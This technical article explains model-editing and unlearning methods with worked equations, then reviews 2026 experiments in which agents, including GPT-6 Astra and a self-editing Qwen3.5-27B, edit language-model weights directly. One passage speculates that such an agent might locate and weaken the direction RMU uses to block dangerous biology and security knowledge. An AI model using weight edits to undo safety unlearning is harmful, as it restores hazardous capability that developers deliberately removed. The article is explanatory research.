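# Model editing and machine unlearning by AI agents: what agents can do, and how removal is verified

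## What do model editing and unlearning do to a model, and what does an agent add?

Model editing and machine unlearning both change a neural network after training. Model editing changes a trained model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes. It aims to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest intact. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned specified data, knowledge or skills. Either may be wanted when a fact goes out of date, a person invokes the European right to have personal data erased, a publisher objects that a chatbot recites its books, or a company does not want its model to explain how to enhance a virus. Retraining the model without the unwanted material would settle many of these cases, but it usually costs too much.

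Until recently, human researchers did all model editing and unlearning. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, AI agents took over parts of this work. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a terminal where it can write and run code. An editor agent chooses and makes changes to another model, called the target model. It was already unclear before agents were involved whether anyone could tell afterwards that the knowledge was gone from the target model. Both this question and the question of what agents can do depend on what the changes consist of, so the methods come first.

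### Weights, forward passes and gradients

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts that add to every token's vector. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of two weight matrices, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. One such run is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change any weights. The intermediate vectors are called activations.

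Training changes the weights using a loss, a number that is large when the network predicts badly. The gradient of the loss gives the direction to move each weight to lower or raise the loss. Ordinary training computes the gradient on a batch of text, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure briefly to a model that already works.

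During training, a model stores a fact in whatever pattern of weights lowers the loss on sentences that mention it. Nobody chooses where the fact is stored, and the same weights also store many other facts, so it can't be deleted directly like a row in a database.

### Suppression and removal

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem. Both involve finding new weights that minimise the sum of three penalties: one for missing the target answer on questions whose answers should change, one for any drift on questions whose answers should stay the same, and one for the size of the change to the weights. The two differ only in the target, which is a specific new answer in editing, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and a neutral response that favours no particular answer in unlearning.

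This description helps show what the methods have in common, but it defines success by answers alone. The older, stricter definition of unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the examples on which performance must hold. It then compares the changed model with a reference model trained without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, note that exact unlearning requires the unlearning procedure to give the same distribution over weights as training without the forget set. Agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish that. They also point out that many unlearning requests for language models name a fact or a skill whose source documents nobody can identify, so nobody can build the reference model.

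Suppose a model has learned from a leaked letter that a woman named Ines Falk lives at 12 Mill Lane. An engineer changes the weights, and the model now answers "I don't know" when a user asks where she lives. The weights may still link her name to the address, so that a user who asks who lives at 12 Mill Lane gets her name. This is suppression, in which the model stops producing knowledge that can still be found in its weights. If the weights no longer hold the address in any recoverable form, that is removal. The model answers the first question the same way in both cases, which is why the stricter definition matters. Showing that the model cannot easily regain the address takes separate evidence, such as a relearning test, which retrains the model briefly and measures how fast the knowledge comes back.

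In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) add a middle level to this distinction, at which a method weakens the internal trace of the knowledge without erasing it. They use "true forgetting" only when the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and conclude that no family of methods they reviewed achieves it.

### ROME: writing one fact into one matrix

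Most later work on model editing builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The method dates from 2022, but researchers still use it. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied it to edit moral judgements in GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7b. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations. They then added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and ran it again, which usually spoiled the correct answer, "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one clean activation at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

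In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLPs. Restoring an MLP's contribution there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

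From this Meng and his co-authors drew a hypothesis about how the middle MLPs store facts. The second matrix of an MLP, call it $W$, multiplies an incoming vector $k$ and produces an outgoing vector $v$. One can read this as a lookup in a key-value store, with $k$ as the key that stands for "Space Needle" and $v = Wk$ as the value that carries what the network has stored about it. If that reading is right, changing a fact means changing the value that one key retrieves. ROME does so with the update

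$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

- $W$ is the matrix before the edit and $\hat W$ the matrix after it.
- $k_*$ is the key for the subject. To get it, ROME runs the model on the subject's name behind 50 short random prefixes, reads the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name, and averages.
- $v_*$ is the new value, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the MLP outputs it.
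- $C$ records which keys ordinary text produces, and how often. ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia as the sum of $kk^{T}$ over the keys $k$ found there.
- $\Lambda$ is the gap between the wanted value and the present one, scaled so that $k_*$ receives exactly the right correction.

The added term is a column vector times a row vector. This makes it a rank-one matrix, which gives ROME its name. Only finding $v_*$ takes much computation. ROME freezes all the weights and uses gradients to search for the vector. The search raises the probability of the new object ("Paris") while keeping the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris but still describes it as a tower.

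To test ROME, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and neighbouring facts that an edit should not change. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones, while 75.4% of the neighbouring facts remained correct, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on all of the edited prompts, but only 40.4% of the neighbouring facts remained correct. Volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning.

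An edit counts as a success when the new object becomes more probable than the old one. That is a reasonable test for editing, but the old association may well survive. Meng et al. also state that ROME edits only one fact at a time, and in only one direction. In their example, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" are separate, so changing both takes two edits. An engineer who edited only the first kind of sentence about Ines Falk would have suppressed the answer only to questions asked in that direction.

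### A rank-one edit by hand

The update is small enough to check on paper. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, and let $C$ be the identity matrix, as if ordinary text produced all keys equally often:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wk_* = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,1)$ currently retrieves the value $(3,4)$. Suppose the edit should make it retrieve $v_* = (5,2)$. The gap is $(5,2)-(3,4) = (2,-2)$. The denominator is $k_*^{T}k_* = 1+1 = 2$, so $\Lambda = (1,-1)$, and the edited matrix is

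$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The chosen key now gives $(2+3,\ 2+0) = (5,2)$, as intended. The key $(1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to $(1,1)$, retrieved $(1-2,\ 3-1) = (-1,2)$ before the edit and retrieves $(2-3,\ 2-0) = (-1,2)$ after it. The edit changed all four numbers in the matrix without changing this second "fact".

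Most keys are not orthogonal to the edited one, and the more another key resembles it, the more that key's value moves. The key $(1,0)$ overlaps with the edited key $(1,1)$, so its value shifts from $(1,3)$ to $(2,2)$, half of the full correction. This is a small example of collateral damage, the loss of abilities that an edit was meant to leave alone.

The matrix $C$ is there to steer the damage away from common keys. Suppose ordinary text produces keys along $(1,0)$ four times as heavily as keys along $(0,1)$, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same arithmetic then gives the added term

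$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ -0.4 & -1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key still maps to exactly $(5,2)$. The output for the common key $(1,0)$ now shifts by only $(0.4,-0.4)$, and most of the unwanted change falls on the rare key $(0,1)$. The output for $(1,-1)$ now changes too, because a key's output stays the same only if the key is orthogonal to $C^{-1}k_*$, rather than to $k_*$.

MEMIT, the successor to ROME by some of the same researchers, solves for many key-value pairs together, so a single change to the weights can edit many facts. AlphaEdit, from 2024, first projects the change onto directions orthogonal to the keys of the knowledge to be preserved, so those keys retrieve exactly what they did before. In the small example, ignoring a term that AlphaEdit adds to limit the size of the change, protecting $(1,0)$ would put the whole correction in the second column. The edited key would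 still get its new value and $(1,0)$ would keep $(1,3)$, but $(0,1)$ would shift by the full $(2,-2)$.

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT shows when edits accumulate. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits in sequence to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3. At the end, 98.9% of the CounterFact edits held with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. The score for neighbouring facts, which was 89.5% before editing, fell to 67.9% under AlphaEdit and 51.6% under MEMIT. It can fall under AlphaEdit despite a mathematical proof that the method leaves preserved knowledge undisturbed, because the proof covers only the keys used to build the projection. Those keys are an estimate of the model's knowledge from Wikipedia, typically 100,000 facts, and the method treats small components along them as if they were zero. A subject close to an edited one can easily fall outside that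 protection.

### Unlearning by further training: gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Model editing requires a new answer to replace the model's current one. The best-known unlearning methods don't need a replacement answer. They train the model further, using a loss designed to make it forget a chosen set of data, called the forget set.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training lowered the prediction loss on the forget set, so gradient ascent raises it again. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The method then minimises

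$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ is the average over the forget set. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. Halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69, whether the probability was one half or one in a billion. The method goes on earning the same reward for pushing down answers that have already become negligible, and it keeps moving weights that the rest of the model needs.

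Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the damage that gradient ascent does to a model catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, researchers can teach a model about them, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a reference model that was never trained on those. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the reference model at its sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. Models trained this way tend to end up repeating words or producing gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the best step to stop at varied between cases with no discernible pattern.

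Their remedy, NPO, changes the loss to

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ a positive number that the user sets. As the answer's probability falls towards zero, the term inside the logarithm approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero, where it stops. The gradient turns out to be the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

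$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. Once an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the weight is about 0.02 if $\beta$ is 1, so that example has almost no effect on the update. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang et al. proved that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

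On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO combined with an ordinary training loss on the retain set was the only method that convincingly forgot 10% of the authors while keeping the model useful. After some tuning of how much the retain set counted, it also managed 50% and 90%. Here, "convincingly" means that a statistical test found no difference at the 5% level between the outputs of the unlearned model and those of the reference model. This is good evidence about how the model answers these questions, but little evidence about what its weights contain.

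RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, acts on the activations inside the network and leaves the output probabilities alone. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Let $M(x)$ be the activations of the model in training at a chosen layer, and $M_0(x)$ those of the original model. In the form that Xu and his co-authors describe, the loss is

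$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\|M(x)-c\,u\big\|^{2} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\big\|M(x)-M_0(x)\big\|^{2}$$

The vector $u$ points in a random direction, fixed at the start, and $c$ sets how far to push along it. The first term pushes the activations for text about a topic such as viruses towards this meaningless vector, so that the later layers lack usable information. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* instead used a meaningful direction, calculated by taking the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a dangerous topic and subtracting those for "You are an expert at" it.

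According to Xu and colleagues, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology and security questions and left its accuracy on MMLU, a general test, largely unaffected. RMU's loss function makes the activations at one layer useless on certain inputs, but it has no term for whether the knowledge survives elsewhere in the network. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also criticizes RMU for pushing activations without regard to which features carry the dangerous content, although dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in the same activations.

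All of these methods date from 2024 or earlier, and gradient ascent on its own now serves mostly as a baseline, but the ideas behind them are still in use. Shankar et al. report that gradient-based methods dominate the field because they fit the training software that developers already have. Xu et al. still treat NPO as the representative method for acting on outputs and RMU as the one for acting on activations. They also include PISCES, which edits the directions in MLP weights that an interpretability tool has linked to a concept, and methods that control the prompt without changing the weights. Newer variants restrict the update to a small number of added weights or train the model against simulated attempts to recover the knowledge.

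No single unlearning method is best overall in the 2026 survey. In one matched comparison on TOFU, a variant of NPO ranked above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed the memorised answers more strongly. Leaving privacy out of the score reversed another ranking in the same comparison. Anyone who asks an agent for the best unlearning method therefore has to specify the criteria.

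### Editing methods put to use as unlearning

If unlearning is editing with a neutral target, editing methods should also work for unlearning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Editing as Unlearning*. They left the editing methods unchanged but replaced the new fact with a refusal, so that the edit taught the model to answer "I don't know".

The main test used questions about real authors and other facts from pretraining, including 40 questions whose answers the model was meant to forget. The score is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.82 before any change. A good method brings the score close to zero on the questions to forget and keeps it high on the questions to keep. GRACE stores its edits in a separate codebook, and WISE stores them in a side memory. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training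 on the retain set, and DPO trains the model to prefer refusals.

| Method | Origin | To forget | To forget, reworded | To keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | unlearning | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | unlearning | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | editing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | editing | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | editing | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
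| WISE | editing | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | editing | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent, ROME and MEMIT badly damaged the model, and GRACE caused little forgetting. AlphaEdit did best, including when GPT-4 reworded the questions. Li and his co-authors improved ROME and MEMIT by joining every five questions into one, since many questions can share the same refusal. This reduced the number of edits from 80 to 16, and both methods then performed almost as well as AlphaEdit.

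The paper's conclusion that some editing methods are strong baselines for unlearning pretrained knowledge seems fair for Llama-2-7B but is less well supported for other models. The paper rates each method by adding its score on the questions to keep to one minus its score on the questions to forget, so a perfect total is 2. On Mistral-7B, gradient difference gets 1.52, ahead of AlphaEdit at 1.40 and WISE at 1.08. On Llama3.1-8B, AlphaEdit leads again, but the model still scores 0.52 on the questions it was supposed to forget. Gradient difference left Llama3.1-8B answering almost every question, possibly because of the settings, since the unlearning methods used learning rates taken from an earlier benchmark paper.

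The older unlearning methods mostly did better than editing methods at removing knowledge that the model had just learned by fine-tuning. When Li and his co-authors increased the number of such facts to remove from 20 to 40, AlphaEdit reduced Llama-2-7B's score on the questions it should still have been able to answer to 0.01.

The larger limitation is that the experiment measures only outputs. A method whose target is a refusal trains the model to refuse, and the experiment doesn't check whether the old answer is still in the weights. GRACE can't have removed it, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The team did record the probability each model gave to the correct answers, which might have been more revealing. On the questions to forget, this probability is 0.35 for both AlphaEdit and GRACE, although GRACE's model still gave most of the answers. But it is 0.82 for the model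 that MEMIT had ruined, so the measure is hard to rely on.

Luo and colleagues compared editing and unlearning across 13 models, from 1 billion to 123 billion weights, using questions that follow a change through related facts. For instance, if Lyon is now the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower no longer stands in the capital. Edits tended to spread too far and altered related facts by accident. Unlearning tended not to spread far enough, so the models still revealed the old knowledge when asked neighbouring questions. The study tested one method of each kind, AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, so the difference may reflect those two methods more than editing and unlearning in general. Still, the results give a fair idea of how each is likely to go wrong.

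### What an agent adds

The methods above are ordinary programs that a researcher can download and run without an agent, but the results depend on many decisions left to whoever runs them. With ROME, the user must choose which layer to edit. *CounterMoral* used the default layer from EasyEdit, a standard software package, and skipped the search for the place where the model recalls the fact. With gradient ascent, the user must stop the training in time. Zhang and colleagues had to weight the retain set five times as heavily as the forget set to make a model forget half of TOFU, and twelve times as heavily to make it forget 90%. The repair for ROME and MEMIT came from noticing that refusals can be shared. A capable agent could plausibly make such choices case by case, check the results and try again.

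This also makes it hard to tell how much the agent contributed to a result. If an agent runs AlphaEdit with its default settings and the neighbouring facts stay intact, AlphaEdit's projection is what preserved them. A fair test has to use the same method throughout and compare the agent's choices with the defaults, or with a simple automatic search over the same settings.

An agent can take part in roughly three ways, which differ in how much of the work it does. One is to edit the weights itself. In the purest form, weight-space programming, a language model reads the numbers in another network and writes new ones, without any gradient training. The edit to the two-by-two matrix above is a small example. But the matrix that ROME changes in GPT-2 XL has about ten million entries, and its keys aren't labeled with what they represent, so an agent needs a way to find the right entries before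 it can calculate a useful edit.

An agent can also design the algorithm. It writes a new loss or update rule as code, runs it on a benchmark, and revises it based on the score. The changes to the target model still come from gradients, but the agent supplies the idea for the method. If the score measures only the model's outputs, the search will favour methods that suppress knowledge rather than remove it, since suppression is usually the easier way to score well.

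An agent can also run the whole training loop. Given a target model with an unwanted behaviour and a compute budget, it assembles the forget set and the retain set, picks a method, trains, tests, and decides when the behaviour is gone. Researchers used to make that last decision themselves. If the agent bases it on the model's answers to a handful of prompts, it can't tell whether the behaviour is still encoded in the weights.

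## Can an agent repair a language model by editing its weights directly?

An agent has repaired a language model this way at least once, for one kind of fault. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They class it as a blog post, as Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. In its best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to a Czech news report, Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, the team also released complete logs, with the prompts, Astra's replies, the code it ran and the edited networks.

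### How Astra stopped Qwen from looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On mathematics problems, it tended to repeat the same passage until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, often without giving an answer. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, 85 of the first 96 test answers reached that limit.

Astra worked in a Python environment where it could read and change Qwen's weights. It had practice problems from the training sets of GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder problems), and could run Qwen on them for up to 50 rounds. Each round included many forward passes, because Qwen needs one for every token it writes. Astra computed no gradients and ran no training. The environment had no GPU, according to Thomas in *Une IA modifie directement Qwen*. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours.

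Astra traced the looping to a direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write into the token vectors, and weakened that direction. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a vector, and a vector can contain more or less of it.

In the second matrix of an MLP, the one that ROME edits, each column belongs to one unit inside the MLP and is the vector that this unit adds to the token, scaled by the unit's activity. A column that points partly along the looping direction therefore pushes the model towards repetition whenever its unit is active. The usual way to weaken a direction is to subtract part of it from such columns. If $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $w$ is a column, the new column is

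$$w' = w - \alpha\,(u^{T}w)\,u$$

The number $u^{T}w$ measures how much of the direction the column contains, and $\alpha$ sets the share to remove. For example, if $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w = (2, 1)$, then $u^{T}w = 2$. Removing half gives $w' = (1.4, 0.2)$, which reduces $u^{T}w$ to 1. The part of the column at right angles to $u$ does not change.

Astra changed 131,072 weights across two layers, or 0.016% of the model's total. Such a small edit can have a large effect probably because the model applies the same weights at every token. A slight bias towards repetition acts thousands of times in a long answer, and each repeated passage makes the next repetition more likely.

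IT之家 gives these results for Qwen before and after the edit:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 difficult mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

### An obstacle removed

From the table, Qwen seems to have scored higher because it finished more of its answers. The original model finished only about 7% of its MATH-500 answers and got 7.9% right, so it could hardly have scored higher without finishing more. After the edit it finished about 67%, a rise of 60 percentage points, while its score rose by 40 points. The extra finished answers can therefore account for the whole gain even if Qwen became no better at mathematics.

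Takehi and his co-authors also tried the approach on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, or about four or five more problems out of 500. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could fix. The MIT team concluded that weight-space programming can remove what keeps a model from using an ability it already has, but can't necessarily create one it lacks.

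That seems the right reading, though Gemma isn't a clean control because it differs from Qwen in maker and size as well as in how often it loops. One failure also doesn't show that Astra could never improve a model's arithmetic. The conclusion rests more on Qwen's own numbers.

### What the critics object to

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, collects the main criticisms from the first days after the post. Matthew Honnibal called the post misleading. He objected that its subtitle claims language models can "natively" read and write weights, when "natively" covers very different set-ups. Only three of the experiments limited the agent to raw weights. The agent could use Python in every experiment on a language model, and it could also run forward passes in the Qwen repair.

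Astra's use of Python doesn't undermine the repair, since a human engineer would use it too. Astra formed guesses, tested them on practice problems and kept what worked, which is how interpretability researchers already study networks. The repair is therefore evidence that Astra can experiment on a network, not that it can see a fault by looking at a list of numbers. Neel Nanda, who works in interpretability, took much the same view and described Astra as surprisingly capable at old-school interpretability research. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* quotes a similar explanation from Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier human experiments of this kind.

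It is unclear how much Astra understood about the fault. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may have come from search rather than understanding. With fifty rounds of feedback, that could easily have happened here. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) argues that such edits don't require a language model. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that strictly limits trial and error and edit size, concludes that models still can't edit precisely enough to patch a fault without severe collateral damage.

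Curtis Pyke's objection bears more directly on the size of the result. He reports that the gain in mathematics shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how the software picks the next token from the model's probabilities, for instance how much randomness it allows. The MIT team used the same settings before and after the edit, so the comparison is fair, but the starting score of 7.9% comes from settings under which Qwen almost always looped. Under settings that already let Qwen finish more often, the edit has less to repair. The sixfold improvement is therefore a poor guide to what a user who had tuned the settings would gain.

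Takehi and his co-authors describe their results as early, and they already concede in their conclusion from Gemma that Qwen learned no new mathematics. That conclusion does not address Pyke's point about sampling. Goworek and colleagues add that the MIT team ran most conditions only once. A single successful session shows that Astra can make such a repair, but not how often it would succeed.

### Writing a network from nothing

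The Turing Institute's team repeated the experiments on reading and writing small networks, but not the Qwen repair. The writing experiments are still relevant because they measure how well an agent can choose weights without being able to test them.

In the MIT post, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that the MIT team trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This comparison overstates Astra's advantage, since other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned PPO on the same game, though possibly under a different set-up.

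Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for the Breakout network three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. On Asterix, its networks averaged 66, compared with 53 in the original, and on Seaquest they reached 26, about half the original score. To find out whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, the team made two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's networks for these games averaged 515. The network it had written for the normal game scored almost nothing on them, so Astra must have worked from the rules.

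It is fairly clear how the original Breakout network plays. Only 815 of its weights are non-zero, and many are so large that its units switch fully on or off. A few units track the ball and predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The Turing team asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to translate a Breakout network by Astra back into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. Andreas Maier had made the same point about the original post when he described writing a network from scratch as compiling a hand-designed program into weights.

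Results from earlier models fit this account. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, could write a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but it couldn't yet express the strategy in weights, and its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score between half and two-thirds as much as its programs.

There is no such program for recognising handwritten digits. When the Turing team asked Astra for a network to do this, under the same conditions and without access to the images, its three attempts got 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images right. A simple classifier that compares each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, though it has the advantage of seeing the data. A trained network of the same design as Astra's gets 96.7%. Astra's networks recognised zeros and ones fairly well but only about a fifth of the nines, which suggests that Astra can put a rough description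 of a digit into weights but little more.

These findings are preliminary. They come from a three-day sprint with one to five runs per task, and models from the two families under study wrote most of the code. They still make it less likely that Astra could write new knowledge into a language model the way it writes a Breakout player. Training spreads what a language model knows over nearly all its weights, and an agent can't plan such an arrangement unit by unit.

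### A model that edits itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to a second test of the Qwen repair in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family, access to its own weights and asked it to reduce the number of answers it lost by running out of tokens.

The model worked in a Python session that blocked gradients and optimisers. It could run code up to 200 times and use 20 forward passes, where one pass meant generating a batch of complete answers or reading its activations. A typical test gave the edited and unedited models the same problems with the same random seeds, and counted the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The session also blocked edits that only rescale a whole matrix, because these would act like a change in the sampling settings. This removes one easy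 way to get the kind of gain that Pyke's criticism puts in doubt.

In one session, the model started from a report that 80.5% of its answers hit the limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference in a late layer, which made things worse. It then computed the difference at layer 8, averaging over 20 answers of each kind, and removed 5% of the resulting direction from that layer's two output matrices. Across three tests, this edit corrected 24 wrong answers and made 11 right answers wrong. On 490 problems new to the model, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely statistically significant gain.

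Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure so that their software tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two of those edits produced clear gains on the unseen problems, of 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points.

Fan and colleagues see the withdrawn edits as good judgement, since an edit that fails its tests should not go into use. Yao thinks they show that the agent improvises brittle scripts. The data fit both readings. Withdrawing an edit does no harm, but more than half of the sessions produced no repair, and the researchers' software provided the check that protected the model.

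The paper also emphasizes that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights and each new edit replaced the last, so the later edits did not build on the earlier ones. Three unrelated edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

The edit that gained 6.6 points was closer to a crude overall adjustment than to a repair of a specific fault. It added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer that uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and keeps a running summary of the text. With this change, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

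The team's other task did involve a faulty part. They took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one MLP matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with very strong noise. The damaged copy solved none of the 200 test problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair it, and said only that some values were corrupt. After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the layer-30 matrix and at most about 162 in any other. The model capped every weight beyond 15 times the typical size, in that matrix and in 19 others that it also suspected. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the test problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model had tested the repair only on written problems, but the repair also raised the copy's average over six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%.

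The model diagnosed the damage better than it repaired it. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy reached 55.0%, so the changes to the 19 healthy matrices had lowered the score by 22 points. The model submitted the whole edit without ever isolating the change to the damaged matrix.

Smaller models in the family did much worse. The 2B model made no edit. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their own weights, and the 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. They may well be right, but they ran only one session per task for each of the smaller models, and all the models came from one family.

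### What a repair implies for deleting knowledge

Takehi and his co-authors list unlearning as a possible use of weight-space programming. Goworek and colleagues reply that unlearning already has established methods, and that it would take much stronger evidence to show that weight-space programming has big advantages over them. Neither the Qwen repair nor Fan's experiments included an attempt to delete anything.

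The Qwen repair shows that a test score can badly understate the abilities in a model's weights. Before the edit, Qwen solved about 8% of the problems in MATH-500. The ability to solve at least 48% was already in the weights, but it was blocked until Astra changed 0.016% of them, without any training. Some unlearning methods deliberately block abilities in a similar way. RMU, for example, trains a model to push its activations for dangerous text towards one fixed direction. An agent with Astra's tools might be able to find that direction and weaken it, though this has not been tested.

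The same operation could in principle weaken a direction that carries a piece of knowledge, but an agent would find it harder to tell when it had finished. Destroying one part of a network may leave an ability almost intact, because the rest of the network can carry it. In Fan's damaged copy, the repair never restored the original contents of the eight overwritten rows, and the values the model left in them bear no relation to the old ones. The copy could still get within 3.5 points of the undamaged model.

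Looping also gave both agents a clear signal. It spoiled most of the answers in both models' starting diagnoses, and the score rose when an edit fixed it. An agent that has to delete Ines Falk's address gets a much poorer signal, because its test score looks the same whether an edit has removed the address or only suppressed it.

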